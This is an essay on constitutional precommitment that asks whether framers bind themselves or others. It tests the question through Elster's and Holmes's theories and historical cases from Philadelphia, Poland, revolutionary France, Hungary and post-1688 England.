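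In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, a chapter first printed in 2006, Elster (2009) took up the case in which self-binding should be easiest to find. Constitutions regulate legislatures, and legislatures sometimes write them. Elster rejected as too simple both the view that such a legislature binds itself and the view that it uses the constitution to bind others and so enlarge its own freedom of action.

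A constitution can bind its makers in one clause and others in another, so the distinction applies better to clauses than to whole constitutions. For example, a legislature that writes a constitution might strip the president of his veto, which restrains him and frees the legislature, but also require two-thirds of its own members to amend the text. "The legislature" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the institution, which may last for a century, or its members, who may be replaced within a few elections.

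### Did Elster raise the standard?

Rothwell accepts that Elster made a mistake, but she thinks he misidentified it. In 1979 he preferred public side bets and changes of desire to physical restraint, and she points out that this preference disappears from his later discussion of constitutions. There, she argues, he judged constitutions inadequate by comparing them to Ulysses's ropes, although his own earlier theory had not required ropes. She reasons that if the prospect of his friends' sarcasm can bind a smoker, a constitution can bind a government by ensuring that someone, such as fellow citizens, allied countries or trade partners, will treat a breach as serious.

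Some passages support her. In the Spanish article, Elster argues that even a rule that really targets its makers is not self-binding in a strict sense, because Ulysses made it impossible for himself to give in to the Sirens, whereas constitutions usually make change only difficult. He also treats cost as second best when he remarks that international lenders can only raise the cost of breaking a commitment. He would have had less reason to see it that way in 1979.

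But the same article shows that he had not abandoned softer devices. In the sentence that introduces the strict sense of self-binding, he also promises a less strict one. The supermajorities and delays he ranks highest don't make any action impossible, and neither does Hungary's court. He says that individuals can make an unwanted action either physically impossible or too burdensome to carry out, and he gives an example of each from cocaine addiction.

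His example of a self-imposed penalty comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A clinic in Denver let patients write a letter incriminating themselves, leave it with the staff and submit to random drug tests. If a test came back positive, the clinic sent the letter. One patient, a doctor, addressed his to the state medical board, confessing that he had broken the law and asking it to revoke his licence. Elster's other example is a single mother called Jeannette, who accepted an invitation to smoke crack with friends. She worked out how much she needed for food and rent, gave that money to a neighbour and told her not to return it before Monday, however much Jeannette begged.

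Elster chose the examples to show that the right device depends on the danger. A recovering addict who feels a craving may still be able to think about losing his licence, so a penalty can stop him. Someone already under the influence may be unable to weigh any consequence, and then only putting the money out of reach will work. In politics, this suggests that fines, delays and public disgrace can restrain a government that still weighs consequences, but may fail against one that is panicking. Elster's view is more nuanced than the demand for physical impossibility that Rothwell attributes to him, although he did not apply it consistently to constitutions.

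Her criticism also applies to only one of his two claims. If disgrace is enough to bind, then constitutions can bind, and the worry about missing ropes is much weaker. But this doesn't settle whom they bind. A government sixty years after the founding may fear disgrace for breaking a rule that other people made, whereas the smoker exposed himself to disgrace by telling his friends.

Rothwell answers this by denying that a commitment has to be chosen by the person who has it. She thinks Elster mistook the conditions under which an individual can rationally restrain himself for the limits of commitment in general. On her account, a constitution can commit people who never agreed to it, and she readily admits that this makes constitutional precommitment undemocratic. She may be right that people have commitments they did not choose. But this concedes Elster's claim in 2000 that some people make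 the rule and others live under it. She keeps the word "precommitment" by dropping the idea that these are the same people.

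## Whom framers bind in practice

Elster's 2000 claim is about what framers try to do, so testing it requires evidence about particular framers: whom they expected to hold power next, what they gave up, and what their rule did once in force. Elster had already collected a good deal of this evidence. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster 1995) sorts the motives of constitution-makers into reason, passion and interest. It then divides interest into that of the framer himself, that of a group such as his party or state, and that of the institution he sits in.

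### How interests shape a text

Framers' personal interests shape constitutions only occasionally, but their influence can be easy to recognise. In 1992 the Czech parliament provided for a senate. Many people saw this as an inducement to Czech members of the Czechoslovak federal assembly, who would get seats in the new chamber if they voted to abolish the federation. The deputies later broke the promise because they did not want these rivals to get public attention, and three years later nobody had scheduled a senate election. The same deputies required parliament's consent before anyone could prosecute one of them for any offence, which Elster remarks let them escape traffic penalties.

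At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Benjamin Franklin worried that if senators were paid well, people could accuse the convention of reserving places for itself. Elster (2011), in *Les décisions collectives (suite)*, quotes him pointing out that some of the younger delegates would probably end up in the Senate.

Group interest influences framers much more. Large parties usually want majority voting in single-member districts, and small ones want proportional representation. Parties with a strong presidential candidate want a strong presidency, and the others try to weaken it. In federations, small states ask for equal representation and large states for representation by population. Framers who act on these motives are mostly thinking about their rivals, because the seats and powers they want for their own side would otherwise go to someone else.

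A body that helps draft a constitution acts from institutional interest when it writes a large role for itself. Elster drew four predictions from this idea for Eastern Europe after 1989, where every constituent assembly was also the ordinary legislature. He expected the assemblies to favour parliament over the executive and the courts, and to create parliaments with the same number of chambers as their own. Presidents who took part would press for a strong presidency, and the assemblies would keep the power to amend the constitution for themselves.

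Most of these predictions held. The last one bears most directly on self-binding, because a parliament that distrusted its own later impulses could require a referendum for amendments, or the agreement of a second parliament after an election. Only Romania required a referendum, and its deputies could still get around the constitution by overruling the constitutional court with a two-thirds vote. Bulgaria required three votes on three different days, but even this left the decision with the same deputies.

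The prediction about courts was wrong. No court took part in the drafting, yet the new constitutional courts were strong except in Poland and Romania. Institutional interest cannot explain why parliaments would create a body able to strike down their own laws.

Elster reports in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* that Tom Ginsburg, Zachary Elkins and Justin Blount, using a much larger set of constitutions than his, did not find the general pattern of legislatures writing legislature-centred texts. He doubts their classification because the set includes thirty-three constitutions of the Dominican Republic, four of them enacted by the dictator Rafael Trujillo. His doubt is reasonable, since an assembly that obeys a dictator reveals little about what assemblies want for themselves. But without the larger set, the pattern rests on a few dozen Western cases that Elster picked and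 read himself.

Some framers have acted against their interest. In 1990 Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the rules for electing Czechoslovakia's constituent assembly. Majority voting would have let their movement, Civic Forum, sweep the election, but they chose proportional representation so that other parties, including the Communists, would be represented. One of Havel's associates later told Elster that they were winners who had accepted "a degree of self-limitation". In 1919 the German Social Democrats wrote women's suffrage into the Weimar constitution although they did not expect women to vote for them.

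These cases refute Seip's "never", but they do not quite fit the older theory. Havel acted because he thought the other parties ought to be there, not to guard against a weakness he expected to give in to later.

Framers rarely admit to self-interest, so their speeches are poor evidence of their motives. A large party that wants majority voting talks about stable government, and a small one that wants proportional seats talks about fair representation. Better evidence comes from whom a rule exempts, who voted for it, and what its supporters reveal unintentionally.

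### The American two-term limit

The Twenty-second Amendment to the United States Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, had won four elections in a row. Late in the 1944 campaign, his Republican opponent, Thomas Dewey, called a sixteen-year presidency "the most dangerous threat to our freedom ever proposed" and asked for a two-term limit (National Constitution Center, *FDR's third term decision and the 22nd amendment*). Roosevelt died in April 1945. The Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1946, and the House passed the amendment in February 1947.

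Time magazine reported at the time that all 238 Republicans present voted for the amendment, but only 47 Democrats did. Teaching American History's *House Debate on the 22nd Amendment* describes those Democrats as largely conservative southerners. Everett Dirksen, an Illinois Republican, told the House that the amendment would repair a shattered tradition, but conceded that there might be "an element of political frustration" in it. Adolph Sabath, an Illinois Democrat, said he had heard Republicans call it an anti-Roosevelt resolution, and asked why they could not let the man rest in peace. The Contrarian's *75 Years Ago, The U.S. Imposed Term Limits on Presidents* reports both remarks.

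The Twenty-Second Amendment could not restrain Roosevelt, who was dead. It did not restrain his successor, Harry Truman, because its text, reproduced in Constitution Annotated's *Twenty-Second Amendment* (2022), exempts anyone holding the office when Congress proposed it. The members of Congress who voted for it put no limit on their own terms. They meant to limit future presidents, and the party-line vote suggests that the Republicans had in mind another Democrat as popular as Roosevelt. John McCormack, the Democratic whip, objected that the amendment "ties the hands of future generations".

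Truman could have run again in 1952 but chose to retire. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, was the first president the amendment stopped. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Twenty-Second Amendment Timeline*, he was still popular in 1960 and observers believed he could have won a third term. In 1986, during Ronald Reagan's second term, a Republican congressman introduced a bill to repeal the amendment, and Democrats introduced similar bills during Bill Clinton's second term.

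The Republican Party, which had voted unanimously for the limit, was therefore the first to lose a candidate to it. If the party counts as the rule's maker, it was bound by its own rule, like the party whose ban on subsidies kept it from saving a shipyard. If the makers are instead the 285 people who voted yes, hardly any of them had a presidential career that the amendment could shorten. Elster's generalisation about aims fits the case either way.

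### Poland's presidency and Piłsudski

The Polish framers of 1921 had one man in mind, Józef Piłsudski, who had taken charge of the new state in November 1918 and was its most popular politician. Lewandowski, in *The Procedures of Election the Head of State*, explains that the parties of the right, led by Piłsudski's opponent Roman Dmowski, expected him to become president, so they tried to reduce the president's powers. Polish History adds that his admirers also expected this and were ready to give him the widest powers possible. The constitution of March 1921 followed the French Third Republic and left the most important powers with the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Piłsudski said in 1930 that its framers had constructed it "ad hominem", against him personally.

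Elster uses the same constitution to illustrate two motives. Parties without a strong candidate wanted a weak president (group interest), and a parliament drafting a constitution wanted a strong parliament (institutional interest). Both motives lead to the same clauses, so we cannot tell them apart from the text alone. According to Polish History, parliamentarians themselves acknowledged the calculation about Piłsudski, which is better evidence of motive than the text. Neither motive involves the framers distrusting their own future judgement.

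The 1921 limits on the presidency were written to restrain Piłsudski, but they ended up binding two other men. Piłsudski turned the presidency down, complaining that the president could only put pressure on other institutions and had no rights of his own. In December 1922 the two houses elected Gabriel Narutowicz instead, and a nationalist murdered him five days after he took the oath. Stanisław Wojciechowski then held the weakened office until May 1926, when Piłsudski took power in a coup.

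Piłsudski's camp kept the constitution for a while and exploited its gaps. In September 1926 the Sejm passed a vote of no confidence in two ministers, and the prime minister resigned with his whole cabinet. President Ignacy Mościcki, after consulting Piłsudski, reappointed the same cabinet. The constitution did not provide for this case, so the Sejm could do nothing.

In 1935 Piłsudski's followers replaced the constitution with one made for him, under which the president answered only to God and history. President Mościcki signed it on 23 April, and Piłsudski died on 12 May. Piłsudski had wanted Mościcki to step down in favour of Walery Sławek, who had helped to write the new constitution, but Mościcki stayed. When the Sejm elected Sławek as its speaker three years later against Mościcki's wishes, Mościcki dissolved parliament, and Sławek lost his post to a president whose power he had helped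 to establish.

The Polish framers twice designed an office for a particular person, and both times someone else held it. They misjudged who would hold power, not what the rules would do. Entrenchment prolongs such mistakes because the text stays in force after the guess behind it proves wrong.

### The assembly that barred its own members

The best candidate for genuine self-binding comes from France. On 16 May 1791 the constituent assembly, which had been at work for two years, took up draft articles on the legislature that would replace it. The committee's draft allowed members of one legislature to stand for the next. Maximilien Robespierre moved that the assembly first declare its own members ineligible. *Discussion du projet de décret sur l'organisation du Corps législatif* records the argument that followed among Robespierre, Thouret and their colleagues over whether even to hear the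 committee's reasons. Most members shouted for an immediate vote, and one called for a roll call so everyone would know who wanted to be re-elected.

Robespierre gave his reasons later in the sitting. The assembly was about to settle the legislature's powers and how voters would choose it. He said that members who hoped to sit in that legislature could not be impartial about either, and that judges step aside from cases in which they have even an indirect interest. He wanted the members to finish their work as men who would soon be ordinary citizens again.

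This comes very close to what Elster required in 1979, because the members would give up an option to change how they themselves decided in the following weeks. In the 1995 essay, Elster says they wanted to shield themselves from institutional interest.

But in the same speech, part of the exchange with Cazalès and colleagues in *Reprise de la discussion sur l'organisation du Corps législatif*, Robespierre also attacked clever speakers who dominate one assembly through tactics and use that position to prepare their domination of the next. The ban applied to everyone, but a provincial deputy with no prospect of re-election gave up nothing, while the leading orators lost a platform they had every reason to expect to keep. When one member asked for more debate, the Comte de Custine remarked, to applause, that the opponents obviously wanted to be re-elected. In his later paper, Elster lists vanity,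 malice, vengeance, self-interest and a wish to derail the revolution as motives alongside enthusiasm, which he thinks was also real.

During the sitting, Jean-François Rewbell proposed extending the ban to members of later legislatures, but the assembly passed over his amendment. The decree it adopted, almost unanimously, therefore applied only to the people voting on it, which complicates the usual picture of self-binding.

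The other detail is that the members were already carried away when they bound themselves. Briois de Beaumetz warned the assembly against being seduced by its own virtue and asked it to wait a day, since good reasons would be just as good tomorrow. The members shouted him down. Elster quotes one member's biographer, who described the framers as "drunk with disinterestedness".

Every member of the constituent assembly, including Robespierre, lost power, and none sat in the legislature that met that October. But the ban covered only that legislature, and Robespierre returned to national office in September 1792, when voters elected a new constituent body, the Convention.

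Elster has argued that a legislature writing a constitution can bind itself in a loose sense, but that a convention that disbands when it has finished has no enduring self to bind. The French ban shows that this self can be a set of people rather than an institution. The constituent assembly ceased to exist in September 1791, but its 1,200 or so members remained ineligible.

The same assembly was much worse at keeping the rules for its own debates. In July 1789 it had decided that members could not discuss a proposal on the day it was made unless the matter was urgent, and that they had to discuss legislative and constitutional proposals on three different days. On the night of 4 August it ignored these rules and virtually abolished feudalism in one sitting. Norway's constituent assembly of 1814 broke a similar rule four days after adopting it. Elster observes that both assemblies broke their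 rules because of the emotions that the rules were meant to contain.

The delegates at Philadelphia agreed to debate in secret because they knew that vanity might keep them from changing their minds once they had taken a position in public. That rule lasted, and James Madison's notes of the debates appeared only decades later. It may have held when the French delay rule did not because most delegates had nothing to gain by breaking secrecy, whereas the delay rule blocked something nearly everyone in the room suddenly wanted. The French ban on re-election also held better than the delay rule. The members could not lift it once they had dispersed, and the electors and new deputies who could have let them back in had no particular reason to.

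### Limits as insurance

The framers in these cases knew, or thought they knew, whom a rule would constrain. Framers often do not know this, and they may accept limits on everyone, including themselves, because they cannot be sure of winning. Political scientists call this political insurance. It differs from guarding against one's own weakness and from accepting limits in order to borrow more cheaply.

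A small model with invented numbers illustrates the choice. A party expects to govern for a share *q* of the time. If power has no limits, the party gains *G* from governing freely and loses *L* when a rival does so. Its expected result is *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*. If both sides accept limits, the party gives up the gain and escapes the loss, which puts its result at zero. So it accepts mutual limits if

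(1 − *q*)*L* > *qG*.

Let *L* be 100 and *G* be 60. A party that expects to govern half the time compares an expected loss of 50 with an expected gain of 30, so it accepts. A party that expects to govern four-fifths of the time compares 20 with 48, so it refuses. The break-even point is *L*/(*G* + *L*), or 0.625 here.

Now suppose the first party accepts, wins the next three elections, and comes to expect to govern four-fifths of the time. It would now reject the bargain, but it lacks the two-thirds vote needed to repeal the constitutional limits, so it is restrained by limits it adopted to restrain its rival.

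In the model, a majority also has no reason to accept a limit on itself as insurance if it can write one that applies only to a particular opponent, as the Polish right believed it could. The decision depends as much on the size of the loss as on the odds. If party leaders fear that a rival would put them in prison, *L* might be 300 rather than 100. Even a party that expects to govern four-fifths of the time then compares 60 with 48 and accepts the limit.

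Hungary in 1989 looks like such a case. According to Elster's later paper, Communist leaders negotiating the transition at the Round Table Talks insisted on a strong constitutional court to protect themselves in case they lost the first free election. They expected a new parliament to pass harsh laws punishing members of the old regime and the court to strike those laws down, and both happened.

Elster's view of this court has changed. In 1995 he wondered whether the Hungarian framers had foreseen how strong it would become, and he later cited it as an explicit act of self-binding. In the 2015 paper, he describes it as protection that one group acquired against its successors. The provision that created the court was the same throughout, but new evidence about motives made the case look less like self-binding and more like binding others.

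Tom Ginsburg gave the insurance theory its best-known form in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), which compares Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea. He argued that framers create stronger courts when power is more evenly divided during drafting. South Korea's 1987 constitution came out of a contest among evenly matched leaders, none of whom could count on winning the presidency, and produced the most powerful of the three courts. In Taiwan, one party dominated for decades, and the court gained strength only gradually.

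Three countries give little basis for choosing this explanation over others. In 2014 Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested it in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found that countries were more likely to adopt judicial review when electoral competition was closer, which they measured by the gap in seats between the two largest parties. They found no such support for explanations based on federalism or the spread of international norms.

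Ran Hirschl offers a less even-handed version in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), which examines Canada, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa. He argues that an elite that expects to lose its majority hands power to judges, whom it expects to share its values, so that elected successors cannot undo what it cares about. He calls this hegemonic preservation. South Africa's National Party, for example, had long rejected a bill of rights but came to support one as white rule was ending.

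In the model, such an elite expects *q* to fall towards zero, so it gives up almost nothing by accepting limits. The limits formally apply to everyone, but they restrain almost only other people. The difference between the two theories matters for Elster's claim because the insurance buyer knowingly accepts a real chance of being restrained, whereas Hirschl's elite restrains its successors and calls the result a limit on everyone.

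Both theories usually infer motives from circumstances, the kind of inference that Elster made in 1979 about elections and later regretted. The correlation between close competition and strong courts does not show that any framer reasoned like an insurance buyer. Showing that requires testimony of the sort that exists for Hungary.

Electoral competition may also damage courts after they are created. Maria Popova's *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012) compares court cases in Russia and Ukraine around the turn of the century. Ukraine had much closer elections, yet its courts were less independent. Popova argues that insecure governments put more pressure on judges because they have more to gain from a favourable judgment before the next vote. The model leaves this out because it assumes that a limit will hold once both sides accept it.

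### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits make it possible to check how often a limit holds, because the date it should take effect is known in advance. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), by Versteeg and four co-authors, covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay. None simply ignored the constitution. Most sought an amendment, and others asked a court to reinterpret the limit, installed a loyal placeholder, or adopted a new constitution and argued that it restarted the count.

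About a third of the attempts failed, mostly because of popular resistance and much less often because a court blocked them. The figures show that presidents who wanted to stay thought it worth finding a legal way to do so. It is unclear how many of the presidents who left on time did so because of the limit, since some did not want to stay and others expected to lose.

Restarting the count of terms bears most directly on who binds whom, because the president trying to escape the limit is often the one who introduced it. Senegal adopted a constitution with a two-term limit in 2001, under President Abdoulaye Wade. When he sought a third term in 2012, he argued that his first did not count because it had begun under the old constitution, and the Constitutional Council agreed. Voters then defeated him. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé used a new constitution to run for a third term in 2020 and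 won, but soldiers overthrew him the following year. President Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire relied on a 2016 constitution in the same way and won a third term in 2020 and a fourth in 2025.

Wade had endorsed a limit that would eventually apply to him, so a reader of the 2001 text could have taken it for self-restraint. But when he reached the limit, he treated it as a rule for later presidents.

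## Holmes's defence of inherited constraints

If framers mostly write rules to restrain rivals and successors, the successors may ask why they should keep those rules. The American political theorist Stephen Holmes took up that question in his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. He argued that some inherited rules give the living a power they would otherwise lack. The essay opens with Rousseau's contrary remark that it is absurd for the will to chain itself for the future.

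### Jefferson, Paine and the rights of the living

Holmes had to answer a challenge that goes back to Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, written while the French were drafting their constitution, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take its income during their lifetime. If a man could oblige whoever held his land after him to pay his debts, he could consume the income of several generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Heirs often pay such debts, but only because their society's law requires it. No such law governs relations between successive generations, so Jefferson compared them to independent nations.

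Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. Using mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year and a constant 348,417 people over twenty-one. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded up to nineteen years. He held that a debt, law or constitution expires at that point because most of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead, and that enforcing it any longer would be "an act of force and not of right".

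Jefferson anticipated the objection that people who can repeal a law are as free as people whose laws expire automatically. He rejected it because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal.

Paine attacked the same target in *Rights of Man* (1791), his reply to the politician and writer Edmund Burke. Burke had relied on the English Parliament's promise, made after the revolution of 1688, that posterity would obey the new royal line for ever. Paine called the "vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of all tyrannies.

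Madison had already sent Jefferson his doubts in February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he pointed out that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens, and that a debt incurred to repel an invader also benefits people not yet born. He thought it was enough that the debts passed on did not exceed the benefits. He also feared that if every law lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over whether to renew the old arrangements.

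Madison's most far-reaching objection concerned majority rule, which Jefferson had taken for granted. Madison saw nothing in the law of nature that lets fifty-one people decide for forty-nine. He thought they could do so only under an earlier agreement that required everyone's consent. People who come of age later never gave that consent. So if inherited rules have no authority without fresh consent, a majority has no authority over the young until each of them has accepted majority rule. Madison avoided this result by treating silence as tacit consent. Sánchez-Cuenca rejects this, since silence may reflect only the difficulty of changing the rules, as with the two-thirds rule on property.

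### Why a people needs a procedure first

Holmes defends inherited constraints without relying on tacit consent. As Kis (2009) summarises the argument in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, a collection of individuals cannot act as one body until it has settled how to decide, and it cannot move on to matters of substance if the procedure can be challenged every time. Framers who want later generations to be able to cooperate must therefore make the procedure hard to revise.

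An invented case shows why the procedure has to come first. Nine villages want to build one bridge, at a northern, middle or southern site. Four villages rank the sites north, middle, south. Three rank them south, middle, north, and two rank them middle, south, north. If the site with the most first choices wins, the northern site wins with four votes. If the site with the fewest first choices drops out and the villages vote again, south beats north by five to four. If they vote on each pair of sites, middle beats north by five to four and south by six to three.

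Three ordinary rules thus lead to three different sites. The villages could vote on which rule to use, but each would favour the rule that gave it the site it wanted, and they would still need a rule for counting that vote. Unless they already have one, the nine villages cannot settle on a site and the bridge will not be built.

Holmes compares the basic rules of a constitution to rules of grammar. A child does not choose the grammar of her first language, and it rules out countless strings of words, but without it she could say nothing. Sánchez-Cuenca quotes Holmes's half-joking summary that "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands." On this view, a generation that threw off every inherited rule could not govern itself, because it would have no way of establishing what it had decided.

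### What this concedes to Elster

Holmes accepts Elster's later point that framers bind successors who had no say in the rules. But he argues that the rules are not merely an imposition, because successors gain from them an ability to act together that they could not easily have created themselves.

This argument is about what rules do, so it belongs with what Elster called the functional use of precommitment and does not depend on the framers' motives. At the Philadelphia convention, Madison warned that the poor might one day outnumber the comfortable and "secretly sigh" for a more equal share of life's blessings. Sánchez-Cuenca reports that Madison saw the Senate as the safeguard. The Senate has also helped to give Americans a settled way of passing laws, so a rule can enable successors even when its makers meant it to restrain them. Elster could accept all of Holmes's case for inherited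 procedures and keep his own view of framers' aims.

People can benefit from an inherited rule without having bound themselves to it. A child benefits from her grammar, for example, but nobody would say that she bound herself to it. Holmes's phrase about hands obscures this. If a people has no hands until someone ties them, the people cannot have tied them.

Holmes drew much the same conclusion in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*. He argued that collective choice presupposes majority rule and so cannot have produced it, which is close to Madison's point in 1790. In rejecting the comparison with Ulysses, he said that a founding people has no captain. A compact political elite, however, can already act together and write rules that suit its interests. This brings the later Holmes close to Elster's view of who makes constitutions.

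### How far the argument reaches

One way to test the argument is to remove a rule and ask whether the people could still reach a decision. Without a rule for choosing representatives, or a date on which their terms end, nobody could say who sits in parliament or whose votes make a law. But if the two-thirds rule protecting the large estates disappeared, the landowners would lose a protection and the legislature could still decide the matter, with 151 votes out of 300.

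Some rights pass this test better than others. Holmes defends limits on majorities because they protect the public deliberation on which democracy depends. Freedom of speech has a good claim to count as an enabling rule, because a majority that can jail its critics cannot learn what voters would think after hearing them. A right to keep one's estate needs a different defence. The claim for free speech is still weaker than the one for election rules. Sánchez-Cuenca observes that we can easily conceive of a statute that violates basic rights, but not of one without a procedure that makes it a statute.

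Holmes notes in the 2012 chapter that American liberals want rigid limits on racist majorities but not on majorities that redistribute wealth, and he finds conservatives no more consistent. Defending limits as enabling rules could settle some of these disputes, but only where the limit helps people to decide.

Sánchez-Cuenca gives a constitutional ban on budget deficits as an example of a rule that fails. Such a ban would settle a disputed question of economic policy without making possible any decision that was impossible before. In 1982 an amendment to impose one won 56 per cent of the vote in the United States House of Representatives, short of the two-thirds it needed.

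A veto for one group is also hard to defend in this way. Article V of the United States Constitution says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate unless it consents. Some rule has to allot the seats, but that does not justify protecting this one from ordinary amendment. Until 1808 the same article barred amendments to a clause that kept Congress from banning the import of slaves. The clause's defenders could say that Georgia and South Carolina would have stayed out of the Union without it, so it too made common government possible. But then any concession that a faction can extract for its cooperation counts as "enabling", and the enslaved people harmed by this one were not represented at the convention.

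In a review of Holmes's 1995 book *Passions and Constraint*, St. John finds the argument valuable but faults Holmes for refusing to admit any necessary tension between constitutional limits and popular decision-making. The examples support that criticism.

The case for entrenching election rules also has a gap. Holmes shows that a procedure must stay fixed while people use it, but not that a majority should be unable to change it. Law (2005) explains in *The Paradox of Omnipotence* that Britain's Parliament can make or unmake any law. That includes election laws, yet Parliament still reaches decisions.

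Sánchez-Cuenca gives a reason for some entrenchment. Political rules, unlike rules of grammar, create winners and losers, so if nothing made them hard to change, some coalition would always want to rewrite them. The British case suggests that this danger is real but that ordinary politics can sometimes contain it.

### Enabling rules and commitments

A rule that creates the power to decide may not commit anyone. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that such rules usually don't. He relies on a distinction from his Sunday trading example, between committing oneself to a rule and being committed by it. In his view, a commitment changes the options someone already has, by removing some or making them less attractive. The rule that a country has a parliamentary government creates options, as the rule for how the king moves does in chess. Framers who entrench it commit themselves and others to keeping it, but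 the rule doesn't commit anyone to a course of action.

Sánchez-Cuenca illustrates the difference with American trade policy. The constitution gave Congress power over tariffs, and in 1930 Congress passed a notoriously harmful tariff act under pressure from producers. In 1934 it let the president negotiate lower tariffs with other countries. Congress gave up part of its power to get a result its members could not reach while each defended his local industries. Sánchez-Cuenca counts this as a commitment, though a limited one, since the president could cut tariffs by no more than half and his authority expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Sánchez-Cuenca would not call it a commitment if the constitution had given the president control of tariffs from the start, even if the framers had foreseen the same problem.

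Even in making this commitment, Congress was not simply binding itself. Democrats passed the act over Republican opposition, by 274 votes to 111 in the House, and the president who gained the power was a Democrat.

The distinction is partly about words, and Sánchez-Cuenca says he would accept calling constitutional rules "preventive commitments". But it still shows a limit of Holmes's argument. Holmes explains why successors should value a procedure they did not choose, but he does not explain who gave up an existing option to control a later choice. Waldron likewise denies that settling a procedure is precommitment, though Kis defends Holmes against him.

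### Rulers who gain by limiting themselves

Holmes makes a separate argument about people who already hold power and give some of it up. In the 1995 book he traces it to Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French defender of absolute monarchy. According to St. John, Holmes reads Bodin as advising the king to stop trying to save souls and punish heretics, because this provoked rebellion. On this reading, the king should accept these limits because they would make him more powerful, not out of moral scruple.

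In 2012 Holmes applied this reasoning to political elites. A government that wants to borrow cheaply has a reason to bind itself even when no popular movement threatens it. Holmes contrasted this self-restraint with the clause in the United States Constitution that protects contracts, which creditors and their allies inserted to bind others and resist the demands of debtors.

The best-known historical case is England after 1688. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) begins with a king who wants a loan. He has some reason to repay it, because he will want to borrow again, but that reason weakens when war threatens his survival and he stops caring much about later years.

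Suppose he owes 100 and the ability to borrow again is worth 20 to him in each future year (the numbers are invented). If he values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, future credit is worth 20 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 180, so he repays. If war lowers that fraction to eight-tenths, future credit is worth only 20 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 80, so he keeps the money. Lenders who foresee this will charge more from the start or refuse to lend.

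The early Stuart kings gave lenders good reason to worry. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

After the revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown could not raise new taxes or change the terms of its loans without Parliament, which represented the owners of wealth. Parliament began to set aside particular taxes in advance to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to a large loan became the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent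 of national output to about 40 per cent. Interest rates fell over the following decades, as a selection from North and Weingast's list of long-term loans shows.

| Date of loan | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| April 1697 | £1,400,000 | 6.3% |
| July 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| March 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| March 1728 | £1,750,000 | 4% |
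| May 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |

Later economists have questioned how much of this the revolution explains. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, which reuses North and Weingast's title, found that the risk premium on British government debt (the extra interest lenders demand because the borrower may not repay) stayed high after 1688 and even rose in the following decades. The table also shows that lenders were still charging the new regime 14 per cent five years after the revolution. Because the fall took almost forty years, a good deal of it may be due to a growing record of repayment, or to cheaper credit in general.

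Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of 1688 on narrower grounds. He thinks the Stuarts' main problem was that nobody trusted them to respect Parliament's rights, and that Parliament's answer was to put time limits on taxes. Charles II and James II had received the customs revenue for life. William got it for six months, then another six months, then a year. Cox measures the strength of Parliament's threat to let revenue lapse as

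*T*(1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>/(*P* + *T*),

where *T* is the yearly revenue that will lapse in *n* years, *P* is the permanent revenue and *r* is the discount rate. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox treats £0.7 million as permanent. The other £2.2 million, lapsing in a year and discounted at 10 per cent, comes to £2.0 million, or 69 per cent of the total. The figure for James II was 7 per cent.

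Parliament also became much more willing to grant taxes. Receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had more than doubled by 1695. A government with that much more revenue can carry more debt, so borrowing could have grown quickly even if lenders were slow to lower their rates.

### Is this an exception to Seip's remark?

Other people imposed most of the limits on the Crown, whatever happened to interest rates. In Sánchez-Cuenca's version, a sovereign learns from past wars and commits himself in peacetime not to seize funds in the next one. But North and Weingast say that rulers have very seldom kept their promises through good behaviour alone, and that the winners of 1688 constrained the Crown. William took the throne on terms that Parliament had set, and he knew that two earlier kings had lost theirs. He benefited, because Parliament agreed to fund the government and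 he could fight a major war against France. But he accepted other people's conditions in return for money, so his case is a poor counterexample to the claim that people in politics try to bind others.

The promises to lenders are a better example. By earmarking taxes and creating the Bank, the king and Parliament together made it harder for themselves to default. Law points out that the settlement moved the problem of unlimited power from the Crown to Parliament, which can repeal its own laws and so cannot bind itself legally. But default would have hurt the wealth holders whom Parliament represented and endangered the next loan. Such consequences are enough to count as self-binding by Elster's 1979 standard, under which a smoker can bind himself by exposing himself to his friends' sarcasm.

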